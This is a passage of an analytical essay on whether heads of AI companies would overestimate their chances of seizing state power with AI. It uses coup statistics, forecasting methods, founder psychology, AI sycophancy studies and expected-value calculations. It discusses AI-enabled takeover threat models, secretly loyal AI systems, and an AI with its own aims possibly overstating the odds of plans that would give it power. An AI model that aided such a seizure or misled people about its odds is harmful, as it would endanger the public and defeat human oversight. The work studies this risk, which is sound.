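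People tend to doubt that they can beat others at something hard. This might restrain a leader who sees the attempt as a contest, but one who sees it as a project to complete would be more likely to overestimate the chance of success. Detailed planning probably encourages leaders to see it as a project, because it directs their attention to their own steps, which are much easier to imagine than how thousands of other people would respond.

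## Setting odds when nothing like it has been tried

Someone thinking of seizing power with AI has no record of similar attempts, but could estimate the odds from records of coups and other takeovers, or use a mathematical rule for cases with little evidence. The best-known rule and the largest of those records both give a chance of about one half, for different reasons.

### Forecasting from similar cases

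*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps for applying reference-class forecasting to large projects. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of past projects broad enough to yield meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new one. The forecaster then finds the spread of outcomes in that class, and finally judges where in the spread the new project belongs. The forecaster doesn't have to imagine what might go wrong, because the outcomes already reflect the problems that past projects ran into.

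Suppose a baker plans to open a shop in 8 weeks, but 40 similar shops took 16 weeks on average. The baker should start from 16 and move towards 8 only as far as such plans have helped predict which shops open quickly. If they have helped little, the baker might move a quarter of the way, to 14 weeks. The baker should also widen the range around the forecast towards the range of times for the 40 shops.

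Even a brief reminder of other cases can reduce overconfidence. Flyvbjerg describes new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the others in their subject. Another group first answered questions about their own and their classmates' entrance scores, and their expectations were 20% lower, though still too high. Both groups already knew the scores. Yet Flyvbjerg reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and found none that used a reference class.

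All three steps need past cases. A forecaster who has none can widen the reference class until it contains some, but the wider it gets, the less its members resemble the plan. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a class is harder to choose when precedents are scarce, as with unfamiliar technology, and that the method may miss outcomes that have no precedent. These limits matter a great deal for a seizure attempt, though they matter little for most projects, which are new only to the people planning them.

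### One half after no trials

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a short record. If *r* out of *m* trials have succeeded, the rule puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). It assumes that the trials are independent and that every possible success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains that the formula amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

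After no trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. This is only the midpoint between 0% and 100%, though a leader might take it to mean that a seizure attempt has an even chance. The rule gives one half for taking over one country and also for taking over two, which is harder. The answer also depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. If total control, partial control and failure are assumed to be equally likely, the chance of total control is one third.

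Thomas Bayes had started from the same assumption before Laplace, but came to doubt that everyone would find it reasonable. Laplace used the rule to bet 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, since it had risen every day for 5,000 years, and was much ridiculed for it. The forum entry *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that we now know how the sun works, so we no longer consider every rate of sunrise equally plausible. We also know that states have soldiers, courts and officials with reasons to resist, which makes a 5% success rate for outsiders much more plausible than a 95% one.

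An estimate of one half based on no trials also shifts very easily. A single failed attempt would lower it to one third. By contrast, someone who applied the rule to a record of 227 successes in 457 trials would estimate 49.7%, and one more failure would lower that only to 49.6%.

Davidson had faced the problem of a first-ever event before, when estimating the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence by 2036. Davidson's report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, finds severe problems with applying Laplace's rule and treats it as one of a larger family of rules. The forecaster can choose other starting assumptions, guided by common sense and relevant reference classes. In Epoch AI's terms, this means choosing how many imaginary successes and failures to add to the observed ones.

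For example, a forecaster who adds 1 success and 19 failures starts with a 5% chance, and so does one who adds 0.05 of a success and 0.95 of a failure. If the first real attempt succeeded, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 10% and the second's to 53%. A forecaster therefore has to choose the strength of a starting estimate, or prior, as well as its value, and has to base both on something other than the rule.

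### The record of coups

Coups are the most obvious source for a prior. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They counted an attempt as successful if the perpetrators seized power and held it for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. They call the one-week threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the resulting success rate overstates the chance of ruling for decades.

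The Cline Center at the University of Illinois has a larger list, the *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Of the 880 coups that plotters launched, 472 (54%) succeeded. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate to 41%.

The lower figure is more relevant to someone who has only begun to plot, since a government may discover the plot before anyone acts on it. It is still probably too high, because nobody can count the plots that people dropped. The count of conspiracies may also include some that never existed. Powell and Thyne left plots and rumours out of their data partly because governments have reasons to invent them, such as justifying repression.

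Plotters tend to launch a coup only when they expect to win, so the success rate for launched coups is probably higher than it would be if abandoned plots had gone ahead too. Suppose officers in various countries consider 1,000 plans, of which 900 have a 5% chance of success and 100 have a 50% chance. If the officers can tell them apart and launch only the better ones, about half of the launched coups will succeed. But a plan picked at random from the 1,000 would have only a 9.5% chance. The success rate for launched coups therefore applies only to a plan that has been screened in a similar way.

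The record of past coups also gives some reason to doubt plotters' judgement. If plotters acted only when they thought success more likely than failure, and were right about this, noticeably more than half of coups should succeed. Only about half do, so either some plotters overestimate their chances or some knowingly accept worse odds. For example, an officer who expects to be arrested next week might sensibly try a coup with a 30% chance of success.

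Most of these attempts took place in countries very unlike those where the leading AI companies are based. Only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts were in Europe, and 4 of the 12 succeeded. Twelve attempts are too few to establish that the success rate is lower there, because a true rate of one half would produce four or fewer successes about one time in five. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that coups are very rare in robust democracies. This means that few people attempt them, perhaps because they expect to fail, so there are almost no attempts from which to calculate a success rate.

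Elected leaders have sometimes taken over democracies gradually by removing the checks on their own power. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 cases of leaders seizing extra power for themselves, so the coup rate is of little use for judging this route. The route would be a poor match for a company head anyway, because these leaders already held office.

Powell and Thyne would not count a company head's attempt to seize power as a coup, because they require the perpetrators to belong to the military or another part of the state. They set this condition to distinguish coups from revolutions, civil wars and invasions. As a result, none of their 457 cases is an attempt by private outsiders acting alone.

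### Companies and private groups that took over states

Companies have sometimes been behind coups. Davidson mentions the "banana republic", a poor country where a rich American fruit company did business and arranged a military coup. But the company relied on that country's soldiers, who already had the means to take power.

The East India Company went much further. Founded in London in 1600 to trade with Asia, it won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and went on to rule most of India until the British Crown took over in 1858. So a business can end up governing many millions of people. However, the company expanded through a century of wars and alliances while the Mughal Empire was breaking up, with Britain's support and a large army of Indian soldiers. It made no single attempt whose odds anyone could have worked out. In that respect, its rise resembles the gradual route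 to power that Davidson finds more plausible than a master plan.

Private adventurers made more definite attempts. Nineteenth-century Americans called people who led unauthorised military expeditions abroad "filibusters". William Walker, one such filibuster, went to Nicaragua in 1855 to fight for one side in a civil war and made himself president the next year. He would easily pass a seven-day test of success, but armies from neighbouring countries helped drive him out in 1857, and a Honduran firing squad shot him in 1860. Narciso López led expeditions to free Cuba from Spain but never won power there, and the Spanish executed him in 1851.

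In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British army officer, led a plot to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea. Zimbabwe's authorities arrested Mann and dozens of other men when their plane stopped in Harare, before they got near the president. A count of launched coups could leave out this failure, and such omissions are one way a success rate can overstate the chances of someone starting to plan a coup.

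Mercenaries have carried out at least one coup. In 1978, the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the president of the Comoros, a small island country, with about 50 men. Davidson could not think of a coup by mercenaries. Filan suggested Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, who marched on Moscow in 2023, turned back, and died in a plane crash two months later.

The success rate in these cases depends on which attempts are included and what counts as success. If the East India Company, Walker and Denard count as successes and López, Mann and Prigozhin as failures, the rate is three in six. If success requires keeping control for at least two years, Walker becomes a failure and the rate falls to two in six. If only attempts on a modern great power count, the one case left is Prigozhin, who failed and who said his march was not a coup. These cases come to mind because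 they are dramatic, so any rate based on them would leave out an unknown number of little-known attempts.

These ventures are more useful as warnings about what a plan might overlook. Those that succeeded were against weak or divided states, and several ended because another government stepped in. Foreign armies fought Walker, foreign authorities arrested Mann, and French troops captured Denard after another coup in the Comoros in 1995. A leader who thought only about the government they wanted to overthrow would miss this danger.

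### Whether AI makes the precedents useless

Forethought makes the main argument for setting these precedents aside, which is that AI could replace the people whose help plotters have always needed. When Filan asked why arms manufacturers don't stage coups, Davidson said he knew of none that had and gave two reasons. Soldiers have to operate the weapons, and they are strongly committed to the law. The military also buys from several companies, all of which would have to conspire. Davidson expects that AI could remove both obstacles if autonomous weapons replaced soldiers and one company's AI systems made or ran most of those weapons.

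The cooperation of civilians matters as well as that of soldiers. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied and refused to cooperate. If AI could replace everyone whose cooperation matters, a leader who had it would have a better chance than past success rates suggest, because the most common causes of failure would be gone.

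Some people think AI has already begun to reduce the number of supporters a coup needs. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a model like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, makes certain kinds of coup more plausible, mainly because a smaller group could cause targeted disruption. But disrupting a state is much easier than governing it, so this is only limited evidence that a small group could take control.

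But replacing people with machines introduces new ways to fail, and Davidson gives several. If a company secretly made an AI system loyal to the company's leader, someone could discover this years later with a better test. Military equipment would probably run on hundreds of different AI systems, and one company might be unable to control them all. The armed forces also already check what they buy for foreign interference. Davidson thinks these technical problems might be impossible to solve, and that it may be very hard to know in advance whether they are.

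Filan asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop the attempt. They might well do so, unless the leader's company had far better systems than anyone else. Davidson suggests that even two separate companies could greatly reduce the danger by checking each other's models. So the argument that the precedents no longer apply because of AI depends partly on how far ahead one company is, and a leader may be inclined to overestimate that lead.

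A simple calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a private group without AI has a 10% chance of winning the cooperation it needs and, if it does, a 50% chance of overcoming its other obstacles. Its chance of success is 5%. Now suppose AI raises the chance of winning cooperation to 90%, but only if the technology works in conditions where nobody has tried it. If the technology has a 50% chance of working, the group's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%. If the technology has a 10% chance of working, the group's chance of success is 4.5%, slightly lower than without AI.

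In this example, AI improves the odds only if the technology's chance of working is above 11%. Better AI should raise that chance over time, so a record from before AI could become steadily less relevant. But the leader would be replacing a difficulty that has a long history with a new one that has no history. The closest record for the technology may come from other systems that were untried when they were built, such as the pioneer plants that RAND studied. A company could repair a plant that fell short and try again, but someone whose attempt to seize power had just failed probably could not.

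### Combining the plan with a prior

A leader who accepts that some precedents are relevant, but thinks the plan contains real information, can give weight to both. One way is to average the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If *p* is the estimate based on the plan, *q* is the prior and *w* is the weight on the plan, the combined log-odds are:

*w* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *w*) × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

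Suppose the leader believes the plan has a 60% chance of success, and the prior is 5%. In log-odds, these are 0.41 and −2.94. With a weight of 0.3 on the leader's estimate and 0.7 on the prior, the combined figure is 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.7 × (−2.94) = −1.94, or a probability of about 13%.

Averaging the two probabilities directly, with the same weights, would give 21.5%. But this method hardly distinguishes between small priors. A tenfold cut in the prior, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the direct average only from 18.7% to 18.1%. Averaging in log-odds, the same cut lowers the combined estimate from 4.3% to 0.9%. Neither method is the one correct way to combine estimates, so the choice between them is another judgement that affects the result.

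The prior and the weight affect it far more. This table keeps the leader's estimate for the plan at 60%.

| Prior | Weight 0.1 on the plan | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 36% |
| 5% | 7% | 13% | 22% | 43% |
| 20% | 23% | 30% | 38% | 51% |
| 50% | 51% | 53% | 55% | 58% |

The bottom row shows the estimates if a leader takes the prior from the success rate for launched coups, or from the rule of succession with no trials. The combined estimate then stays above 50% whatever the weight, so the leader could nominally take an outside view and still feel reassured. With a prior of 1% or 5%, the result depends mostly on how much the leader trusts the plan.

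For ordinary ventures, the prior and the weight given to a founder's forecast can both come from data. A bank could take the prior from the share of similar firms that survived, and set the weight by checking how well founders' forecasts had distinguished the survivors from the rest. Hyytinen and colleagues found that the forecasts barely did so, which would justify a very low weight. The psychology students' forecasts of when they would finish their theses were too early but tracked the actual times quite closely, so they deserved more weight once corrected for the bias.

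There are no such data for seizures of power with AI. Setting the prior would require a set of similar attempts, and setting the weight would require forecasts for such attempts along with their results. The leader also could not safely take the weight from a record of business forecasts, because those do not involve soldiers or hostile officials.

The leader can still calculate how much weight the plan needs for the combined estimate to reach even odds. If the prior is 5% and the plan seems 60% likely to work, the plan needs a weight of at least 0.88. If it seems 90% likely to work, 0.57 is enough. Greater confidence in the plan therefore makes the prior easier to outweigh, even when that confidence comes from the optimism the prior was supposed to correct.

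## Whether the heads of AI companies share the bias, and who could correct it

No study has measured how well the heads of AI companies judge their own odds, in business or in anything like a seizure of power. The evidence is indirect and comes from their careers, their public forecasts and research on founders who resemble them in some ways.

### Success as evidence of judgement

Several of these leaders founded their companies. Sam Altman cofounded OpenAI, Dario Amodei cofounded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who also runs SpaceX and Tesla, founded xAI. Success on that scale probably takes some judgement, but it also takes luck. Suppose 1,000 people start ambitious technology companies, and 100 of them are excellent judges with a 10% chance of building a giant, while the other 900 are ordinary judges with a 1% chance. On average, ten excellent judges and nine ordinary ones will succeed. Knowing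 that a founder built a giant therefore raises the chance that he or she is an excellent judge from 10% to 53%. That is a large increase, but nearly half of the successful founders are still ordinary judges.

Founders may also learn the wrong lesson from success. Fortune (2023) reported the investor Marc Andreessen's view that Musk "should have lost both Tesla and SpaceX" and saved them by refusing to give up. Someone with that history has good reason to persist despite discouraging evidence. That habit can rescue a company that is short of cash, but it would be dangerous in someone considering a seizure of power, who might not get a second try.

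Experience of founding companies may not help either. Sönke Sievers of the University of Cologne studied forecasts by German start-ups with venture capital. According to a seminar summary from ZEW, a German economic research institute, prior start-up experience was associated with larger forecast biases. Hyytinen and colleagues had found less overoptimism among founders with experience in their industry, but having founded several companies, as Musk has, is closer to the kind of experience Sievers studied.

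### Founders who thought they would probably fail

The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from Musk. According to *Tesla cofounder JB Straubel’s first pitch to Elon Musk failed* (Ventresca, 2026), Musk told shareholders in 2016 that he had given Tesla only a 10% chance in its early days. In June 2026, on the day SpaceX's shares began trading, he told employees that he had given the company "less than a 10% chance of succeeding at all". If he did give those odds, he was far less confident than the shopkeepers Cooper and colleagues surveyed, a third of whom were certain of success.

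Musk made all these statements long after the event. The story was circulating by the time of Stanford eCorner's *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2015), but both companies had already survived their worst crisis, in 2008. The details also vary. After a launch of SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, Musk put the original chance of reaching orbit at 10%, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, and reaching orbit is only part of building a successful company. Straubel, Tesla's first chief technology officer, remembers the team thinking that failure was about as likely as success. Founders usually want success to look likely while they are raising money, but once they have succeeded, long odds make them look more impressive.

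Even if Musk remembers correctly, we can't tell whether his estimates were accurate. People repeat them because both companies succeeded. If 300 founders each started two companies, and each company had an independent 10% chance, about three founders would succeed twice, and any of them could now be telling this story. Without this selection, the two successes would suggest that Musk was too pessimistic, because both companies would succeed 25% of the time if each had a 50% chance, but only 1% of the time if each had a 10% chance.

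If the story is true, it shows that a low estimate of the chances doesn't necessarily stop a founder. On Christmas Eve 2008, Musk put more money into Tesla to keep it from failing. Straubel advises entrepreneurs to attempt something worthwhile even when they are "reasonably sure it might fail". A leader with that attitude might try to seize power without overestimating the chances.

### What founders tell their investors

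Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2021), in *The sandwich game*, compared chief executives who had founded their companies with chief executives hired from outside. A European venture capital firm required the companies it had invested in to forecast their revenue at the start of each year. The researchers checked 320 of these forecasts, from 82 companies, against actual revenue. They measured bias as

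(forecast − actual) / (forecast + actual)

so a forecast of €1.27 million against actual revenue of €1 million has a bias of 0.12. Allowing for differences such as a company's age, size and industry, that was the average for hired chiefs, who overshot by about 27%. Founders averaged 0.07, or about 15%. Founders also overshot by less in a second set of 148 forecasts, which 51 companies had made to a different investor.

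The finding that founders exaggerate their forecasts less than hired chief executives do counts against the idea that founders are dreamers and professional managers are realists. It is much weaker evidence about what founders believe, because Collewaert and colleagues treat the forecasts largely as attempts to impress. They argue that founders exaggerate less because they identify more with the company and have more to lose if investors stop trusting them. One entrepreneur told them that a revenue forecast of 8 million was "an engineered number", and that a forecast of 3 million would have meant getting no money. A founder might privately expect as much as a hired chief executive does but forecast less.

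The companies were also small and fairly old, with average assets of €4.9 million and an average age of 15 years. The founders' forecasts were still too high. The study is a good reason not to assume that Altman or Amodei is more prone to inflated forecasts than the hired CEOs of Google and Microsoft, but it gives no reason to think any of them is well calibrated.

### Their public forecasts

Heads of AI companies make many predictions in public, and some have been right. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported the same prediction from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman also said "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

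On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The forecast came true, though OpenAI chose the definition and, as Fortune (2026) noted, the metrics.

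Altman also predicted correctly, in June 2025, that 2026 would probably bring systems able to reach new insights. AI systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had doubted that language models could reason at the edge of human knowledge, and he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that these results helped to change his mind.

Musk was clearly wrong when he predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The company didn't start carrying paying passengers in robotaxis until 2025, and then only in small numbers.

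Other forecasts are harder to score, including two listed in *The Wire* (2026), part of AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks predictions about AI. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the software industry as a whole, though Amodei later said it had come true inside Anthropic. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. Programmers started using agents widely, but the effect on companies' output is much less clear. In August 2026 the site linked to a report that Meta had dropped a plan to replace many workers with agents.

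These forecasts show that the leaders are sometimes right about developments that many people doubted. Musk and Amodei both erred by expecting too much too soon, as the planning fallacy would predict. But five well-known forecasts are not a fair sample, and none came with a probability, so they can't show whether these leaders are calibrated.

A leader may announce an earlier date than they privately expect, because an ambitious date can attract investors and recruits. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, points out that the announcement came on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. A forecast can also be a target. According to AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, OpenAI redirected resources towards building the automated researcher. A leader who can assign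 hundreds of engineers to make a forecast come true may build up an excellent record without being much good at predicting events outside the company.

An AI developer can train a small model before a large one, measure the improvement and extrapolate. The chips work the same way whatever the developer plans. Politics happens mostly outside the company, and soldiers, judges and foreign governments would respond to an attempted seizure of power and to one another's responses. Nobody can test the attempt on a small scale first to see what they would do.

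Leaders could build a record of forecasts on political questions. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents experts' probabilities for political events alongside those of several AI systems in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). A leader who regularly gave probabilities for the same events would at least find out how well they judged ordinary politics.

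### Boards

A board of directors routinely sees a chief executive's forecasts of revenue, costs and launch dates, so it could work out whether they tend to be too optimistic. But there is little evidence that boards reduce the bias. In Collewaert and colleagues' second sample, having an investor on the board made no statistically significant difference to how inflated a company's forecasts were. Investors in the first sample did tend to give a company a worse risk rating after an inflated revenue forecast. Sievers found smaller forecast errors in German start-ups whose lead investor was a corporation, which may mean that some owners demand better forecasts.

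A board can correct a leader's overestimate only if it knows about it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within a week, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The episode had nothing to do with a seizure of power, but it shows that a board may lack both the information to judge a leader and the support to act on its judgement.

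Directors who learned of a plan to seize power would probably not debate its odds. They would have every reason to remove the leader and call the authorities, so the leader would hide the plan from them. A board is therefore much more useful for obstructing an attempt than for giving the leader a second opinion on it.

### Colleagues

Talking to colleagues can make executives more realistic. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed it with their peers and others consulted ChatGPT, and then all of them forecast again. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. According to Dataconomy (2025), they also gave fewer forecasts with decimal places, a sign that they were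 less sure of the exact figure.

The increase in caution doesn't depend on how one share's price moved over one month, but the improvement in accuracy does, because the cautious group would have done worse if the price had soared. However, these executives talked to people who had no reason to hide their doubts, and a leader planning to seize power would have few such people to talk to.

Secrecy rules out most outside critics and also skews which colleagues the leader consults. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 senior staff would think a plan could work. The leader can't safely ask all 100, so they ask the five who seem most sympathetic, and four say it could work. The leader has then heard 80% support for a plan that only 20% of the senior staff would think could work. Colleagues who are told of the plan and doubt it may also keep quiet, because an objector who knows about the plan is a threat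 to everyone else involved.

Even so, a leader who needs help has to reveal the plan to people who may refuse. If each person approached has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 40% with ten people and 79% with 30. A refusal is also useful evidence, because an engineer who thinks the system will fail, or a manager who thinks the staff will walk out, may know more about that part of the plan than the leader does.

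Forethought fears that AI could replace the people whose help plotters have always needed. If it did, the leader would also lose the people who could have warned that the plan was bad. AI might therefore make the leader's estimate of the odds of success less reliable while improving the odds themselves.

If the leader instead gains power gradually, through steps that each look legitimate, directors and staff will see many of the steps and can object to them. But they would be objecting to an individual step, such as a contract or a change in who controls a system. Nobody would ask whether the final step is likely to succeed, because nobody else would know the leader was considering it.

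### How well AI systems forecast

An AI system may be the only adviser that a secretive leader feels able to consult, and AI systems have become very good forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. If the teams had been equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

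Bots have likely also caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a separate test called ForecastBench (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The institute has to extrapolate because the human forecasts date from 2024, and it plans a new round of them.

We can learn little from these results about a seizure of power, because a tournament can only score questions whose outcome is known. The spring 2026 questions resolved between January and May, and typical ones were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A bot can answer questions like these by looking up earlier deliveries, reading the latest news and allowing for how little most things change in ten weeks. For that reason, Metaculus instructs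 its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo.

A bot that followed the same rule would probably give an attempt to seize power a low chance of success. That estimate might be helpful, but it would come from a general rule and not from any information about how an army would respond to AI. A leader convinced that AI had changed the odds could easily dismiss it.

There is some disagreement about how far the bots' skill extends. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that an AI system now ranks above the superforecasters on one part of its test, which often requires judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a sports database can help with some of those questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It adds that an older model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that almost exactly followed the prediction-market prices it was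 shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but its point about prices is relevant here because no market would quote odds on a secret plan.

The leader's question, whether an attempt would succeed if someone made it, is also conditional. If nobody makes an attempt, nobody can score the forecast. Bots could answer thousands of questions about elections and share prices without anyone learning whether they overestimate or underestimate the chances of such an attempt.

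### Whether AI systems tell people what they want to hear

An adviser who forecasts well can still be too agreeable. In AI systems, researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deception or manipulation.

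Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how agreeable answers can mislead even someone who reasons correctly. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses that the numbers rise by two, and then sees 8-10-12, will feel surer of the guess, even though the new sequence fits both rules. Among people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with its normal settings found it, yet they grew more confident. A leader who told an AI system that officials would probably obey, and asked for examples, might likewise get a list of officials who had obeyed.

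The most extensive experiment on actual decisions is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, from investing to sharing money, after saying which way they were leaning. The chatbot they talked to was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet on average, talking to it moved people away from that leaning, and it made them more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic moderated people's choices less. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, whose sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

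Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because its useful information outweighed its flattery. But in the Nvidia experiment, executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, perhaps because nobody has much useful information about next month's share price. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises research in which language models were themselves optimistic and overconfident about shares. There is even less information about a seizure of power, so there would be less to offset the flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people also became more confident in their decisions after talking to the chatbot, even though it had moved them away from their initial leaning.

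A leader who wanted an honest answer could ask the AI system to argue against the plan, or describe the plan as a rival's. But the head of an AI company has more influence than anyone else over how the company's models behave, and could end up consulting a model that has been trained to agree with them. If the system had aims of its own, as Filan feared, it might also overstate the odds of any plan that would give it more power.

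## How an inflated estimate changes the expected value of an attempt

A detailed plan, flattering advice or a prior of one half can each raise a leader's estimate of the chance of success. Whether the higher estimate leads to an attempt depends on the value the leader places on success (*V*), failure (*F*) and not trying (*S*). Success might mean lifelong control of a state, and failure might mean prison. Not trying means the life the leader would otherwise have, including the company and its prospects.

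### The break-even probability

If an attempt has a chance *p* of success, its expected value is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F*. At the break-even probability, *p\**, this equals *S*. Solving for *p\** gives

*p\** = (*S* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*)

The numerator is what the leader would lose by trying and failing, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and failure. The units are arbitrary, so *F* can be 0 and *V* can be 100. A leader with *S* = 30 then values carrying on as before as much as a gamble with a 30% chance of control and a 70% chance of failure, so *p\** is 30%.

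The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar breakdown to ask when an AI system would have reason to turn against people. His example is an employee who has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. She weighs how much she wants a life on the run with the money, how bad being caught would be for her, how much she likes her present job, and how much she dislikes lying and stealing. The formula can include that last factor as a deduction from the value of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the deduction is 15 points, a leader with *S* = 30 needs a 45% chance of success, so scruples can stop even someone who badly overestimates the odds.

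### The same error in three leaders

Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success, but the leader believes the chance is 40%. With *V* = 100 and *F* = 0, the attempt is worth 10 on average, but the leader values it at 40. Whether this error changes the leader's decision depends on *S*.

| Value of not trying (*S*) | Believed gain from an attempt | True gain | Choice at 40% | Choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
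| 90 | −50 | −80 | No attempt | No attempt |
| 30 | +10 | −20 | Attempt | No attempt |
| 1 | +39 | +9 | Attempt | Attempt |

All three leaders overestimate the attempt's chance of success by 30 points, but only the leader with *S* = 30 acts differently because of it. An overestimate changes the decision only when the break-even probability lies between the true probability and the believed one. Correcting the estimate would keep that leader from making an attempt with negative expected value.

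Nobody knows how many leaders have a break-even probability in that range. If 100 leaders had *S* values spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 10 would make an attempt with a correct estimate and about 40 with the inflated one. Filan's remark about the comfortable lives of AI company heads suggests that most of these heads are near the top of the scale, where the inflated estimate would not lead them to make an attempt.

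### What control of the future is worth to the leader

*S* depends largely on how much more someone wants when they already have a lot. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, self-interested desires usually fade quickly as people get richer, while altruistic ones fade more slowly or not at all. For example, a tenth house adds little to a billionaire's comfort, but rescuing a millionth person from poverty matters as much as rescuing the first.

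Two leaders who agree on every fact about an attempt could still have break-even probabilities more than 600 times apart if they value wealth differently. A leader might have $10 billion now, the equivalent of $10 trillion after taking control of a state, and $100,000 after failing. If every tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to the leader, success means three tenfold increases and failure means five tenfold decreases, so the break-even probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If every dollar is worth the same, it is 0.1%.

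A leader who mainly wants comfort, admiration and safety already has most of what power could bring, and is near *S* = 90. A leader near *S* = 1 might believe that the next thousand years matter far more than anything in one person's life, and would go much better under his or her own control. Forethought argues that AI might let coup leaders stay in power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country leading in AI could end in control of the rest of the world, so the prize could look vast to such a person. Selfish people can have *S* near 1 too. Forethought's examples are someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants to own ever more galaxies as collector's items.

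*S* depends on how much better the leader expects the future to be under their own control than without it, so caring about the long-term future doesn't by itself make *S* low. Someone who trusts elected governments to manage well could care deeply about future generations and still put *S* at 90. The same person might put it near zero if they became convinced that a ruthless rival was about to take over. A leader who puts *S* at 30 might expect the company's lawful influence to secure a good part of what they want, but far from all of it.

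A leader whose break-even probability is 0.1% would maximize expected value by attempting a seizure with a 0.2% chance of success, which many people would think absurd. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, defends a weaker rule, under which a person must choose an option only if it gives at least as high a chance as the alternative of reaching every possible level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. With enough uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains, this rule agrees with expected value in many ordinary cases. But it never requires anyone to take a gamble whose appeal depends on a small enough chance of an extreme payoff. A leader who followed it could rationally decline the 0.2% gamble, though the rule would not forbid taking it. Because 10% is a much larger probability, the rule is less likely to permit declining a gamble with those odds.

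### Whether confidence can pay for itself

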